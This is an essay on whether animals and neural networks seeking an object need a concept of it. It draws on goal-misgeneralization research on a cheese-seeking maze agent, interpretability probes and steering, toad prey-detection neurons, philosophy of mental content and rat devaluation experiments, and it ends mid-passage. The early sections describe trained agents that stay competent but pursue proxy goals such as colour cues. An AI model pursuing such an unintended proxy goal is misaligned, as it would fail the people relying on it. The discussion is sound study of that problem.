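# Does Seeking Cheese Require a Concept of Cheese? Visual Cues and Object Representation in Animals and Neural Networks

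## The question and the tests that bear on it

An animal or artificial agent that repeatedly reaches the same kind of object may not have a concept of that object. For example, a rat finds food at the end of an alley, and a program steers a cartoon mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. People usually say that the rat wants the food or that the mouse's goal is to get the cheese, but something much simpler than an idea of food or cheese could produce the same behaviour.

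A simulated mouse might be trained in mazes where the cheese is always the only yellow object and the only wedge-shaped one. It could have learned at least three different rules, which are to go to the yellow patch, to go to the wedge shape, or to go to the cheese. Its behavior in those mazes fits all three, because each rule leads down the same corridors to the same square. If the cheese is also in the same corner every time, "go to the corner" fits as well.

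Colour, shape and position are cues, meaning features that a system can detect directly and that accompany the goal object (the thing named in the goal, here the cheese) in familiar conditions. A concept of cheese is an internal representation of a kind of thing, which many cues can activate and which serves many purposes. The philosopher Kim Sterelny draws a similar distinction, as Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny begins with "detection systems", which map a cue straight to a response. A state becomes belief-like when a wider range of conditions can produce it, including conditions in the world and not just at the sense organ, and when it can help trigger a wider range of behaviour. Both are matters of degree, so a mouse could have more or less of a concept of cheese.

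### How reward trains a policy

Reinforcement learning is a method of training an agent by reward. At each step the agent receives an observation (for the simulated mouse, the pixels of the maze), takes an action such as a step to the left, and receives a number, the reward. A programmer writes the rule that produces the number, and the rule can be very plain: in one of the games that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a coin is worth 10 and everything else 0. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In the work discussed here the policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers in it. Training runs the policy over and over and adjusts those numbers so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. The aim is a high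 expected return, the average over many runs of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. A short path to the cheese therefore scores better than a long one.

The reward does not refer to cheese. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward function assigns a number to each experience, and a reward of 7 means nothing until something else, such as a preference between ways of behaving, gives it a meaning. The programmer's rule may well mention the cheese square, but training adjusts the policy only according to which runs scored higher. In the mazes above, those runs also ended at the yellow patch and at the wedge.

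A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which uses a mouse and cheese as its example, defines a maze as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Such a maze never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. Adding a few mazes that distinguish the goals may not help much. Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese, the proxy is to reach a yellow patch, and one training maze in 200 puts them in different places. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average return. A policy that always heads for yellow loses at most 0.005 on average, so training can stop there. In general, if the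 share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the tolerance, some policy that always pursues the proxy will meet the stopping rule. This result does not predict which policy a given training run will find.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent out of distribution, meaning in conditions unlike those it met in training, but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A mouse meant to seek cheese has misgeneralized in this sense if it crosses an unfamiliar maze efficiently and stops at a yellow ball. Walking into walls would not count, because the mouse would no longer be competent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. This matters for the question about concepts because a mouse that cannot tell cheese from a yellow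 ball may behave identically to one that can but heads for the ball anyway, and only the second meets the condition.

### Three meanings of "requires"

"Does seeking cheese require a concept of cheese?" could be a question about whether an agent needs the concept to succeed in training, to seek cheese reliably in new conditions, or to have cheese as a goal at all, and the answers may differ.

Success in training does not require a concept of cheese if a simple cue accompanies the cheese throughout. A policy that follows the cue earns the same reward as one that represents cheese, and training measures only reward.

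Reliability is harder, and there are theorems about it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) low under a large range of changes to that environment. Their proof varies the mixture of changes and tracks where the agent's decision flips, then uses those points to work out the causal structure and its probabilities. But the theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's own actions change the environment that determines its payoff, such as walking through a maze.

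A later result does cover mazes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept many different goals, each a sequence of steps to achieve in order, and that succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. From the choices of such an agent one can work out the probability that a given action in a given place leads to a given result. Imagine a slippery ledge. Offer the agent a choice between two bets on 50 attempts to cross it: at most k crossings succeed, or more than k do. A competent agent takes the likelier bet, and its choice switches as k rises past the expected number of successes. If the switch comes near 35, the chance of crossing is near 0.7. For a true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

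√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the length of the longest sequence of steps the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best. With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that comes to about 0.07. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part, which is the usual predicament of a mouse in a maze.

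How much of this carries over to cheese? Less than the titles suggest, I would not say nothing.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model of how actions change the situation but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not how the agent uses that model. They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. The model has to distinguish between situations only as finely as the agent's goals and conditions require. If the mouse never has to tell cheese from yellow wax to reach its goals, it can achieve low regret without representing the difference. To be reliable, it needs something like a concept of cheese only to the extent that new conditions separate the cheese from each of its cues.

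The answer also depends on what it takes to have a goal. On one long-standing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces to Franz Brentano, nobody can desire chocolate unless their mind in some way represents chocolate. Abel and Ho also treat goals as representations. On their account, goals combine with each other and with new knowledge to guide behaviour, unlike reflexes or habits. Langosco and colleagues instead define a "behavioural objective" as the reward function that an agent appears to optimise, which an observer can assign without knowing anything about how the agent works internally. If that is enough for a goal, a mouse could have the goal of getting cheese without a concept of cheese, provided that its behaviour tracked cheese in a wide enough range of situations. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "goal"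 means, which experiments cannot settle.

### Five tests

Experiments can still tell the competing accounts of the mouse apart. The table lists what to expect under each account. Here, "go to the yellow patch" and "go to this shape" both count as simple rules that link a visible cue to a response.

| Test | Example | Go to the yellow patch | Go to this shape | Go to cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
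| Change the look, keep the thing | Cheese, dyed blue and cut into a cube | Ignores it | Ignores it | Approaches, if some other cue marks it as cheese |
| Keep the look, change the thing | A yellow wedge of wax | Keeps approaching | Keeps approaching | Stops once it can tell that this is wax |
| Offer a new route | A wall across the usual path, with the cheese out of sight | Has no guidance until yellow comes into view | Has no guidance until the wedge comes into view | Takes the detour, if it also knows the maze |
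| Change what the thing is worth | The mouse eats its fill of cheese elsewhere | Runs as before | Runs as before | Runs less |
| Alter the internal state | Change the state that guides the approach | That state follows yellow things | That state follows wedges | That state follows cheese across many cues |

Dyeing the cheese without recutting it, or the reverse, separates colour from shape.

The detour and devaluation tests show whether a represented goal guides behaviour, while tests that change an object's appearance or the object itself show what the goal is about. A mouse might represent "yellow thing" richly, remember where it last saw one, and lose interest after having too many. It would pass the detour and devaluation tests without any concept of cheese.

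In outcome devaluation, an experimenter changes the value of an outcome after training and then checks whether the trained action declines. Abel and Ho describe it as a way to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit, since it uses the way a goal combines with new knowledge. The test is hard to apply to artificial agents because most trained policies receive no reward signal once training ends. Setting the value of cheese to zero therefore changes nothing that the policy can respond to.

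In a simulated maze, cheese has no smell or taste. It is only an image and a rule that rewards the mouse for reaching it. A test that changes the object but keeps its appearance therefore has to remove the reward and leave the image. If the agent can't observe that the reward is gone, it will go to the image even if it has an excellent concept of cheese, so the test is fair only when the agent has some evidence of the change.

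Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test of this sort by having a language model navigate small grids to a goal square. In some grids, a key opened a door on the way. In others, they removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of those runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal square in 98.9% of the runs, so the key was more a distraction than a rival goal.

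Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. A mouse that ignores blue cheese may lack the concept of cheese, or it may not have recognised the blue cheese as cheese. Arghal and colleagues list this confusion of goals with capabilities among the main weaknesses of purely behavioural tests. They accept that behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, if the experimenter could design environments freely and the agent pursued its goal perfectly in all of them. Language-model agents are unlikely to be that consistent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's conduct in a new environment, even assuming that a world model guides the agent. These limitations are why researchers are interested in studying agents' internal workings.

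### Looking inside a network

An activation is the number that a unit inside a neural network produces for a given input. In networks that process images, activations are grouped into channels. Each channel is a grid of activations that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a cheese-seeking network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. One stage of that network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

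A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test what information can be read from those activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a guess. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a probe trained to guess whether the input to a translation model is English or French, using only the activations of the model's first layer. If the probe guesses well, that layer carries information about the input's language.

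Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and try to say what the feature stands for.

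Finding information with either tool does not show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives several reasons. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never used later. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property. A sufficiently complex probe may even compute the property itself, from activations that do not represent it in any useful sense. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a direct test, in which language models were trained on a main dataset and on a control dataset where a linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from models trained on either dataset. Similarly, a probe might recover the shape of every object from a mouse network that steers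 by colour alone.

To test whether a network uses information, researchers change its activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. They can erase the direction in the activations that a probe relies on, copy in activations from a run on a different input, or add a fixed vector that pushes towards some property. Mini and colleagues could often redirect their maze network by changing a single activation. If erasing the information makes no difference, the network may still hold a second copy elsewhere. If the behaviour does change, Barez and colleagues warn that the edit may have disturbed several things at once.

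An intervention can also succeed on a mouse that has no concept of cheese. If an activation responds to yellow and the policy uses it to steer, changing the activation will redirect the mouse. To find out whether the activation represents cheese, one has to test whether it responds to the blue cube and the yellow wax.

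## The toad that snaps at anything shaped like a worm

The common toad, *Bufo bufo*, catches prey in a fixed sequence. It turns towards its prey, looks at it with both eyes, snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth. In the early 1960s the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began showing toads moving pieces of cardboard to find out which sights start this sequence. His experiments resemble the test with the yellow wax because the cardboard could look like prey but was never food.

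### Which shapes a toad hunts

In *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*, Ewert (1974) describes putting a toad in a glass cylinder while a small black square circled it, seven centimetres away, against a white background. A toad that takes the square for prey keeps turning to centre it in its view, and Ewert counted the turns per minute. If the toad follows the object all the way round, the number of turns multiplied by the average angle of a turn equals the angle the object has travelled. An object moving at 20 degrees a second covers 1,200 degrees a minute, so a toad that keeps up in 40-degree turns makes 30 turns a minute. The toad makes few or no turns if the object does not look like prey.

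Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, report results for 20 toads. They started with a square 2.5 millimetres wide and stretched it to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times its length. In one series the strip moved lengthwise, like a crawling worm. In the other it moved broadside, which they called the "antiworm". The toads turned more often toward longer worms, up to a limit, and steadily less often toward longer antiworms. The same strip of cardboard could therefore attract the toads or hardly attract them at all, depending on which way it moved.

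Ewert's other shapes fit the same pattern:

| Moving object | What the toad does |
|---|---|
| Square, 2.5 mm wide | Barely responds |
| Square, 5 to 10 mm wide | Turns towards it more than towards any other square |
| Square more than 30 degrees wide in the toad's view | Turns away |
| Row of small squares on one path | Treats it as prey |
| Strip moving lengthwise, with one upright piece added (an L) | Turns towards it less than towards the plain strip |
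| Strip moving lengthwise, with two upright pieces added (a shallow U) | Treats it as an enemy |

Objects that stay still usually draw no response at all.

The toad's rule depends on how the object's shape relates to its movement. In his research summary *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert notes that toads treat a horizontal strip as a worm when it moves sideways and as an "antiworm" when it moves up or down. This preference holds at different speeds and distances, whether the strip glides or moves in steps.

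When a black strip crosses a white background, toads snap at the front end, where a real worm's head would be. When a white strip crosses a black background, they snap at the back end and usually miss. Ewert proposes that the toad aims where the scene is getting darker, which is at the front edge of a black strip and the back edge of a white one. The toad therefore seems to find a worm's head without any concept of a head. If the experimenter removes the object just as the toad fixes its eyes on it, the toad still snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth.

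### The cells behind the choice

Most nerve fibres from a toad's eye run to the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains a map of the visual field. Others run to the pretectal thalamus, a region further forward. Ewert and colleagues recorded electrical impulses from single cells in both regions, and from the eye's output cells, while the strips crossed the part of the view each cell responds to. They then compared the responses of each type of cell with the toads' behaviour.

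For worms of increasing length, the firing of every cell type correlated with the toads' turning at 0.9, so those results could not distinguish the candidates. With antiworms, the correlation was 0.2 for the thalamic cells, between 0.3 and 0.8 for the three types of cell in the eye, and 0.5 for T5.1 cells in the tectum. It was still 0.9 only for another tectal type, T5.2, based on recordings from 18 cells.

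To measure how sharply a cell or a toad distinguishes the two ways of moving, they used the ratio

D = (W − A) / (W + A)

where W is the average response to a strip moving as a worm and A is the response to the same strip moving as an antiworm. A cell that fired 30 times a second for the worm and 10 times for the antiworm would score 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that it fired only for the worm.

Those recordings came from paralysed toads. Later work on freely moving toads, including Schürg-Pfeiffer's *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, also found that T5.2 cells respond best to prey-like objects. In Ewert's recordings, a T5.2 cell's firing rises sharply when a worm-like strip enters the part of the view it covers, and the toad turns just after the peak. When the same strip moves as an antiworm, the cell fires once or twice and the toad stays still. Ewert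 could also make toads turn and snap at nothing by passing a current through the layer of the tectum that holds these cells.

The selectivity comes from something like a subtraction. T5.1 cells respond to an object's length along its path and excite the T5.2 cells. Thalamic cells respond to its extent across the path and inhibit them. After Ewert removed the pretectal thalamus, T5.2 cells also fired strongly for antiworms, and the toads turned towards anything that moved, even large objects they would normally avoid.

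Ewert and colleagues found no cell that responded only to worms. Ewert prefers to call these cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors", because their firing reflects how well an object fits the toad's category of prey. That category includes beetles, woodlice and millipedes, which, like worms, are narrow and move in the direction of their long axis. But "prey" could mean either animals that a toad can eat or anything a toad hunts, and cardboard is prey only in the second sense.

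### How a toad could be wrong

A toad that snaps at cardboard seems to have made a mistake, but it is hard to say why. If an internal state represents whatever causes it, error is impossible. Worms and cardboard strips both make T5.2 cells fire, so the firing would mean "worm or cardboard strip" and the toad would be right both times. Anything else that fooled the toad would also become part of the meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after these "this or that" contents.

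The same problem arises with human thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. A theory of content has to explain how the paper can cause a thought about a cat without being part of what "cat" means. It also has to cover cases that involve no mistake, as when talk of a friend's dog reminds someone of a cat they once had.

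Teleological theories of content try to solve the problem by appealing to functions. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever natural selection or a similar process favoured it for doing. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart still has that function even when it cannot pump. Similarly, a state may have the function of occurring when a worm is present, yet sometimes occur when there is none.

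Fred Dretske developed one of the best-known theories of this kind. In his terms, a state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. R represents C if selection or learning recruited R to guide movement because it indicated C. After that, R can occur without C and be wrong. Fodor doubted that any real state would qualify, because the definition allows no false alarms during recruitment. To qualify, toads' T5.2 cells must never have fired at a drifting leaf while prey-catching was evolving, unless the background conditions somehow excluded leaves.

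Dretske worried more about bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down to the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it upwards and die. The magnet has caused a mistake if the bacterium's state represents oxygen-free water. If the state represents the direction of the local magnetic field, it was accurate and the bacterium was unlucky. Natural selection doesn't settle which it represents, because the magnets helped the bacteria find oxygen-free water only by aligning with the field.

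This is the problem of distal content. The distal object is the thing in the world that an organism detects through light, magnetism or some other signal. A person who sees a chair and walks over to sit on it represents a chair, not the light reflected from it or the pattern on their retina. A theory has to explain why a state represents the distal object rather than any of the intermediate links between the object and the state.

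### Many routes to the same thing

A second sensor would not be enough for the bacterium to represent oxygen. If it could also detect the dimness of deep water, its state might just represent "magnetic north or dim light." More sensors would not help either, because each would only add another item to a finite list of cues.

In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed a stronger condition. To represent a distal object determinately, a creature must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect it. A mouse that met this condition could learn to find cheese by its colour, then its smell, then the sound of a cupboard door, and so on without a fixed limit. No finite list of signals would cover everything that the mouse's internal state had the function of indicating, but every signal it learned to use would indicate cheese.

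Barry Loewer objected that a mouse stops learning when it dies. By then it will have learned a definite number of routes, perhaps twelve, and its state could have represented that list all along. Dretske could answer by counting every route the mouse could have learned, but Loewer was unsure whether this would work. One difficulty is that almost any creature could learn a new route if its body were changed enough. The answer therefore needs to limit which changes count, without already assuming that the state is about cheese.

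The condition also seems too strict for senses that work without much learning. If it held, an animal with an inborn visual system could not misperceive anything until it had learned new ways to perceive it. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring it for having content at all, but he kept it for content that explains behaviour. That left him without an account of how inborn perception represents distal objects.

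Toads fall somewhere between the bacterium and the mouse. They already prefer worm shapes after they change from tadpoles, before they have caught any prey, but experience can alter this preference. Toads repeatedly fed mealworms by hand begin to hunt large moving objects, including the hand. The original preference returns if researchers inactivate a forebrain area involved in the learning. A toad can therefore learn at least one new sign of food, but this is well short of an open-ended ability to learn new signs.

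Toads also keep track of an object's real size. Ewert varied the size of a square and its distance from freely moving toads. Cells in the eye responded to the angle the square filled, which shrinks with distance, but tectal cells responded to its actual size. "Pattern on the retina" is therefore a poor description of what the tectal cells respond to. The problem of distal content remains, since one could still list every combination of angle and distance signal that makes these cells fire.

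### A worm-like thing or toad food

Most philosophers in this debate agree that the toad's state represents something distal, but they disagree about what. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which here controls snapping. When that system helped toads or frogs survive in the past, the state coincided with food where the animal snapped. Because the food nourished the animal, not the light or the retinal image, Millikan concludes that the state represents food, or more exactly that there is food at that spot. The state need not be a reliable sign of food, as long as it coincided with food often enough for the animal to benefit.

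Critics reply that food was not the only condition for the frog's success. The frog also needed oxygen, gravity, and light from the prey reaching its eye. Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity because they are always present, and the content has to be something that varies along with the state. Light is harder to exclude because it does vary. The content could also become absurdly specific. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, or a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so the state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

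Karen Neander argued instead that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. In her theory, T5.2 cells represent something small and elongated that moves along its own length, at a particular place in the view, because they respond to that configuration of visible features. "Toad food" fits their behaviour badly, since food that lies still does not make the cells fire, and many things that make them fire aren't food. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, gives the example of the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which is distasteful to toads but still triggers both the T5.2 cells and an attack.

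The two theories also disagree about when the toad is wrong. For Millikan, the toad makes a mistake whenever it snaps at cardboard. For Neander, the toad's T5.2 cells represent the cardboard correctly even though it can't be eaten, because it is a small elongated thing moving lengthwise. The representation would be wrong if an electrode made the cells fire with nothing there.

Peter Schulte proposed settling the matter without relying on intuitions about frogs. He would accept a theory's description of an animal's state only if it fitted the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour. Schulte thinks Millikan's theory fails this test because it leaves out the properties of being small, dark and moving, which are needed to explain a frog's snapping. It also includes the property of being frog food, even though the explanation doesn't need it. Neander made a related point about vision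 research in general. Researchers assume that a visual system must represent an object's visible surface before it can represent anything hidden behind it, but on Millikan's theory a frog could represent the hidden property alone.

Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an invented species, raises a similar problem for Millikan. The kimu cannot see colour until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Pietroski says that the kimu see and want red, and they would run towards a red flag even if someone planted it among the snorf. Millikan's theory implies that their state represents a place with fewer snorf, even if no living kimu has ever met a snorf or could recognise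 one.

Millikan accepts this result. Her strongest reply is that a property can be part of what a state represents without causing the state. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never represent its food as nutritious, since nobody can see nutrition. If perception could represent only visible features, it would be unclear how a creature could ever think about cheese rather than things that look like cheese. The same difficulty arises for people whose words refer to kinds they cannot recognise. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than watching the sunrise. But a wish to see the sunrise is reason enough, and it also explains the run towards the flag, which a wish to avoid snorf does not.

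Collier replies to Neander that the toad's state has both contents, because a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, and T5.2 firing has the function of varying with both worm-like shapes and prey. "Worm-like" explains how the visual system works, while "prey" explains why snapping is an appropriate response. This division is sensible, but whether the toad was wrong about the cardboard then depends on which content we mean.

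Suppose a state in the cheese-seeking mouse's brain responds only to yellow wedges, and selection favoured it because yellow wedges had been cheese. By Neander's reasoning the state represents yellow wedges, but by Millikan's it represents cheese. Even if Millikan is right, having this state would fall short of having a concept of cheese, since only one cue activates it and it serves only one purpose.

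David Papineau's theory starts with desires, which brings it closer to the question about goals. Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. A desire for food is for food because such desires led people to get food in the past. The theory does not easily explain new desires, which have no history of selection, or cases where people want something other than the effect that selection favoured. For example, people may want sex without wanting babies, even though selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to babies.

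### Detecting and tracking

Sterelny's distinction between detection systems and more belief-like states avoids some of these difficulties, because it starts with how a creature keeps track of a thing and only then turns to what the creature's state means. In Sterelny's example of a detection system, a cockroach runs from a gust of wind. The gust usually comes from a predator's strike, often a toad's, but the cockroach flees from any similar puff of air.

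A reed warbler does better than the toad because it relies on more than one kind of evidence to detect a cuckoo's egg, which may look very like its own. It is more likely to throw out an odd egg if it has also seen a cuckoo near the nest. Sterelny calls this robust tracking. If a cuckoo's eggs match the warbler's more closely, the warbler can no longer rely on their appearance, but it can still use other cues. Sterelny thinks this kind of deception helped drive the evolution of more flexible minds.

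Wayne Christensen objected that the states at the top of Sterelny's scale, which are not tied to any particular response, are not yet belief-like as Sterelny defines them. Christensen also argued that such states, properly understood, are found throughout the animal kingdom, so they can't mark a late step towards human thought. Counting cues also leaves Dretske's problem unsolved. A warbler with five fixed cues is harder to fool than a cockroach with one, but the problem applies to any closed list of cues, whatever its length.

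The toad resembles the cockroach more in the cues it uses than in how it responds to them. It identifies prey mainly by one relation between shape and movement, although touch and vibration can speed up or delay its turn towards the prey. Its next response is less rigid. It stops catching prey in the mating season, and its T5.2 cells respond only weakly when it has eaten its fill. However, fullness reduces its interest in all prey, so this is weaker evidence of a represented goal than outcome devaluation with one particular food would give.

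Toads can also learn to ignore something harmless. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, describe tests with eight worm-like patterns. A toad saw one pattern until it stopped responding and then saw another. Only some of the new patterns revived its hunting, so the toad could tell at least some of the patterns apart even though they all looked like prey. In the wild, this learning may stop a toad from repeatedly chasing leaves in the wind. It makes the toad more selective about what it hunts but does not give it a new way to recognise food.

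Whether any of this involves representation is still in dispute. Many people would say that the bacterium represents nothing and is simply pulled along by a magnet. Dretske's 1986 condition would deny determinate content to any creature that can't learn new routes to the same object. Neander required less. A toad's T5.2 cells have the function of responding to certain things and can fail to do so, and in her view that is enough for a simple perceptual state to represent something without being a concept.

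In *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, Egan (2022) thinks that Neander has won the argument with Millikan, but that representation doesn't help explain the toad's behaviour. Researchers could say what the T5.2 cells' function was only after they had found the cells, measured exactly what makes them fire and traced how their firing leads to a turn. By then they had already explained how the toad recognises prey, and calling the firing a representation of a worm-like thing was just a convenient way of describing what the cells respond to. Egan allows that this description makes it easier to compare toads with creatures that think in concepts, and lets us say the toad has misrepresented something when the cells fire for the wrong reason. But it adds no predictions about the toad to those of the causal account.

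## The rat that stops working for food it no longer wants

A full toad loses interest in all prey, so a better test needs an animal that no longer wants one food but still wants another. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, created this preference in rats by pairing one food with illness, then tested whether the rats still worked for that food.

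### How outcome devaluation works

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019). Adams and Dickinson then removed the lever. They let each rat eat one of the foods, made the rat ill with an injection of lithium chloride, and repeated this until it refused that food. The experimental group came to refuse the food they had worked for, and the control group came to refuse the free food. When the researchers returned the lever, pressing it produced nothing, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

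Each step rules out a simpler explanation. If the lever had stayed in the box, a rat might have felt sick soon after pressing it and learned to avoid it. If the control rats had never been ill, the experimental rats might have pressed less only because illness had made them sluggish or wary of the box. Both groups had eaten both foods and been sick. They differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one the lever had produced.

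Testing without pellets matters because a rat that pressed and received a disgusting pellet could learn on the spot to stop. In this test, it can rely only on what it learned in training and what it has since learned about the food. All rats press less once food stops coming, so the evidence is the difference between the groups. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats work for food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

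*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a more recent version of the experiment. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free pellets and an injection straight afterwards. They had a ten-minute test without food the day after the last session and a 15-minute test with food the day after that. The groups in such experiments tend to be small. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, had eight rats in each group. By the end of training, the rats averaged between five and seven responses a minute on each of two devices.

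The 1981 result is hard to explain if reward merely strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Food would then make the rat more likely to press when the lever is there, but the link would hold no record of which food had strengthened it. Both groups should therefore have pressed equally.

### A desire and a belief

Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. Under the desire criterion, the action must depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome, which researchers test by devaluing the outcome. Under the belief criterion, it must depend on this because the animal has learned that the action causes the outcome.

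The belief criterion is needed because a rat might press less without any belief about levers. The box might make the rat more active by reminding it of food, and this effect might weaken when the food is nauseating. Experimenters can rule this out by training each rat to perform two actions that earn different rewards in the same box. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trained 36 thirsty rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They then lowered the value of one drink, and the rats selectively cut back on the action that had produced it. The box was equally associated with both drinks, so it could not explain the difference.

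Contingency degradation tests the belief more directly, by leaving the food as attractive as ever and changing what the action does. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes it in terms of two probabilities: p(O|A), the chance of the outcome given the action, and p(O|no A), the chance of the outcome without it. Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in ten and waiting brings none. The experimenter now adds free pellets until waiting also brings one time in ten. Presses pay exactly as often as before, but they no longer make any difference:

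p(O|A) − p(O|no A) = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

A rat that is sensitive to what its action causes should stop pressing. If the experimenter raises the second probability to 0.2, each press lowers the rat's chance of getting food, and pressing should fall even faster. Balleine reports that both rats and people respond to such changes, and that people also change their judgements of how much their action causes the outcome. Disrupting the link between one action and its outcome does not affect other actions.

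### The same press as a habit

After enough practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Psychologists call this a habit and usually explain it as a response that the surroundings trigger directly.

The amount of practice may not be the real cause. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a well-practised rat stops experiencing how its food varies with its effort, because its effort hardly varies any more. Some reward schedules hide that relation from the start. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of paying. If B is the number of presses a minute and n is that chance, the rat earns

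Y = nB

pellets a minute. With n = 0.1, going from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles the food from 1 pellet to 2. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and extra presses in the meantime earn nothing. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for this:

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average wait and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. With t = 1 minute and a = 1, the same doubling of effort raises the food from 0.91 to 0.95 pellets a minute. A rat could hardly notice.

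The schedules have the effect this account predicts. In a 1983 experiment that Perez and Dickinson describe, Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on ratio and interval schedules so that a press was equally likely to produce food on either. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. The early attempts to show a devaluation effect, which all used interval schedules, had failed. But rats trained on interval schedules remained sensitive to devaluation if they had two levers to choose between, each producing a different food.

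### Stored values and a model of outcomes

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, explain the difference using two ways of choosing an action in reinforcement learning. A model-free controller stores one number for each action, its expected long-run reward, and updates it from experience. It doesn't record what the reward was. A model-based controller stores what each action leads to and, separately, how good each outcome is. It uses both to calculate an action's value when it needs to choose.

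A hypothetical rat has two levers. The left one gives a sugar pellet on half of its presses, and the right one gives a grain pellet on 40% of them. While the rat is healthy, each pellet is worth 1 to it. After long training, the stored values settle at about 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, and the model gets the same values by multiplying each pellet's probability by its worth. The rat then becomes ill in a separate room with no levers, and the illness reduces the worth of sugar to 0.

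| | Left lever (sugar) | Right lever (grain) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, before illness | 0.5 | 0.4 | Left |
| Stored values, after illness | 0.5 | 0.4 | Left |
| Model, before illness | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Left |
| Model, after illness | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Right |

The stored values can catch up only through more pressing. A simple rule moves the stored value Q a tenth of the way towards the reward r that follows each press:

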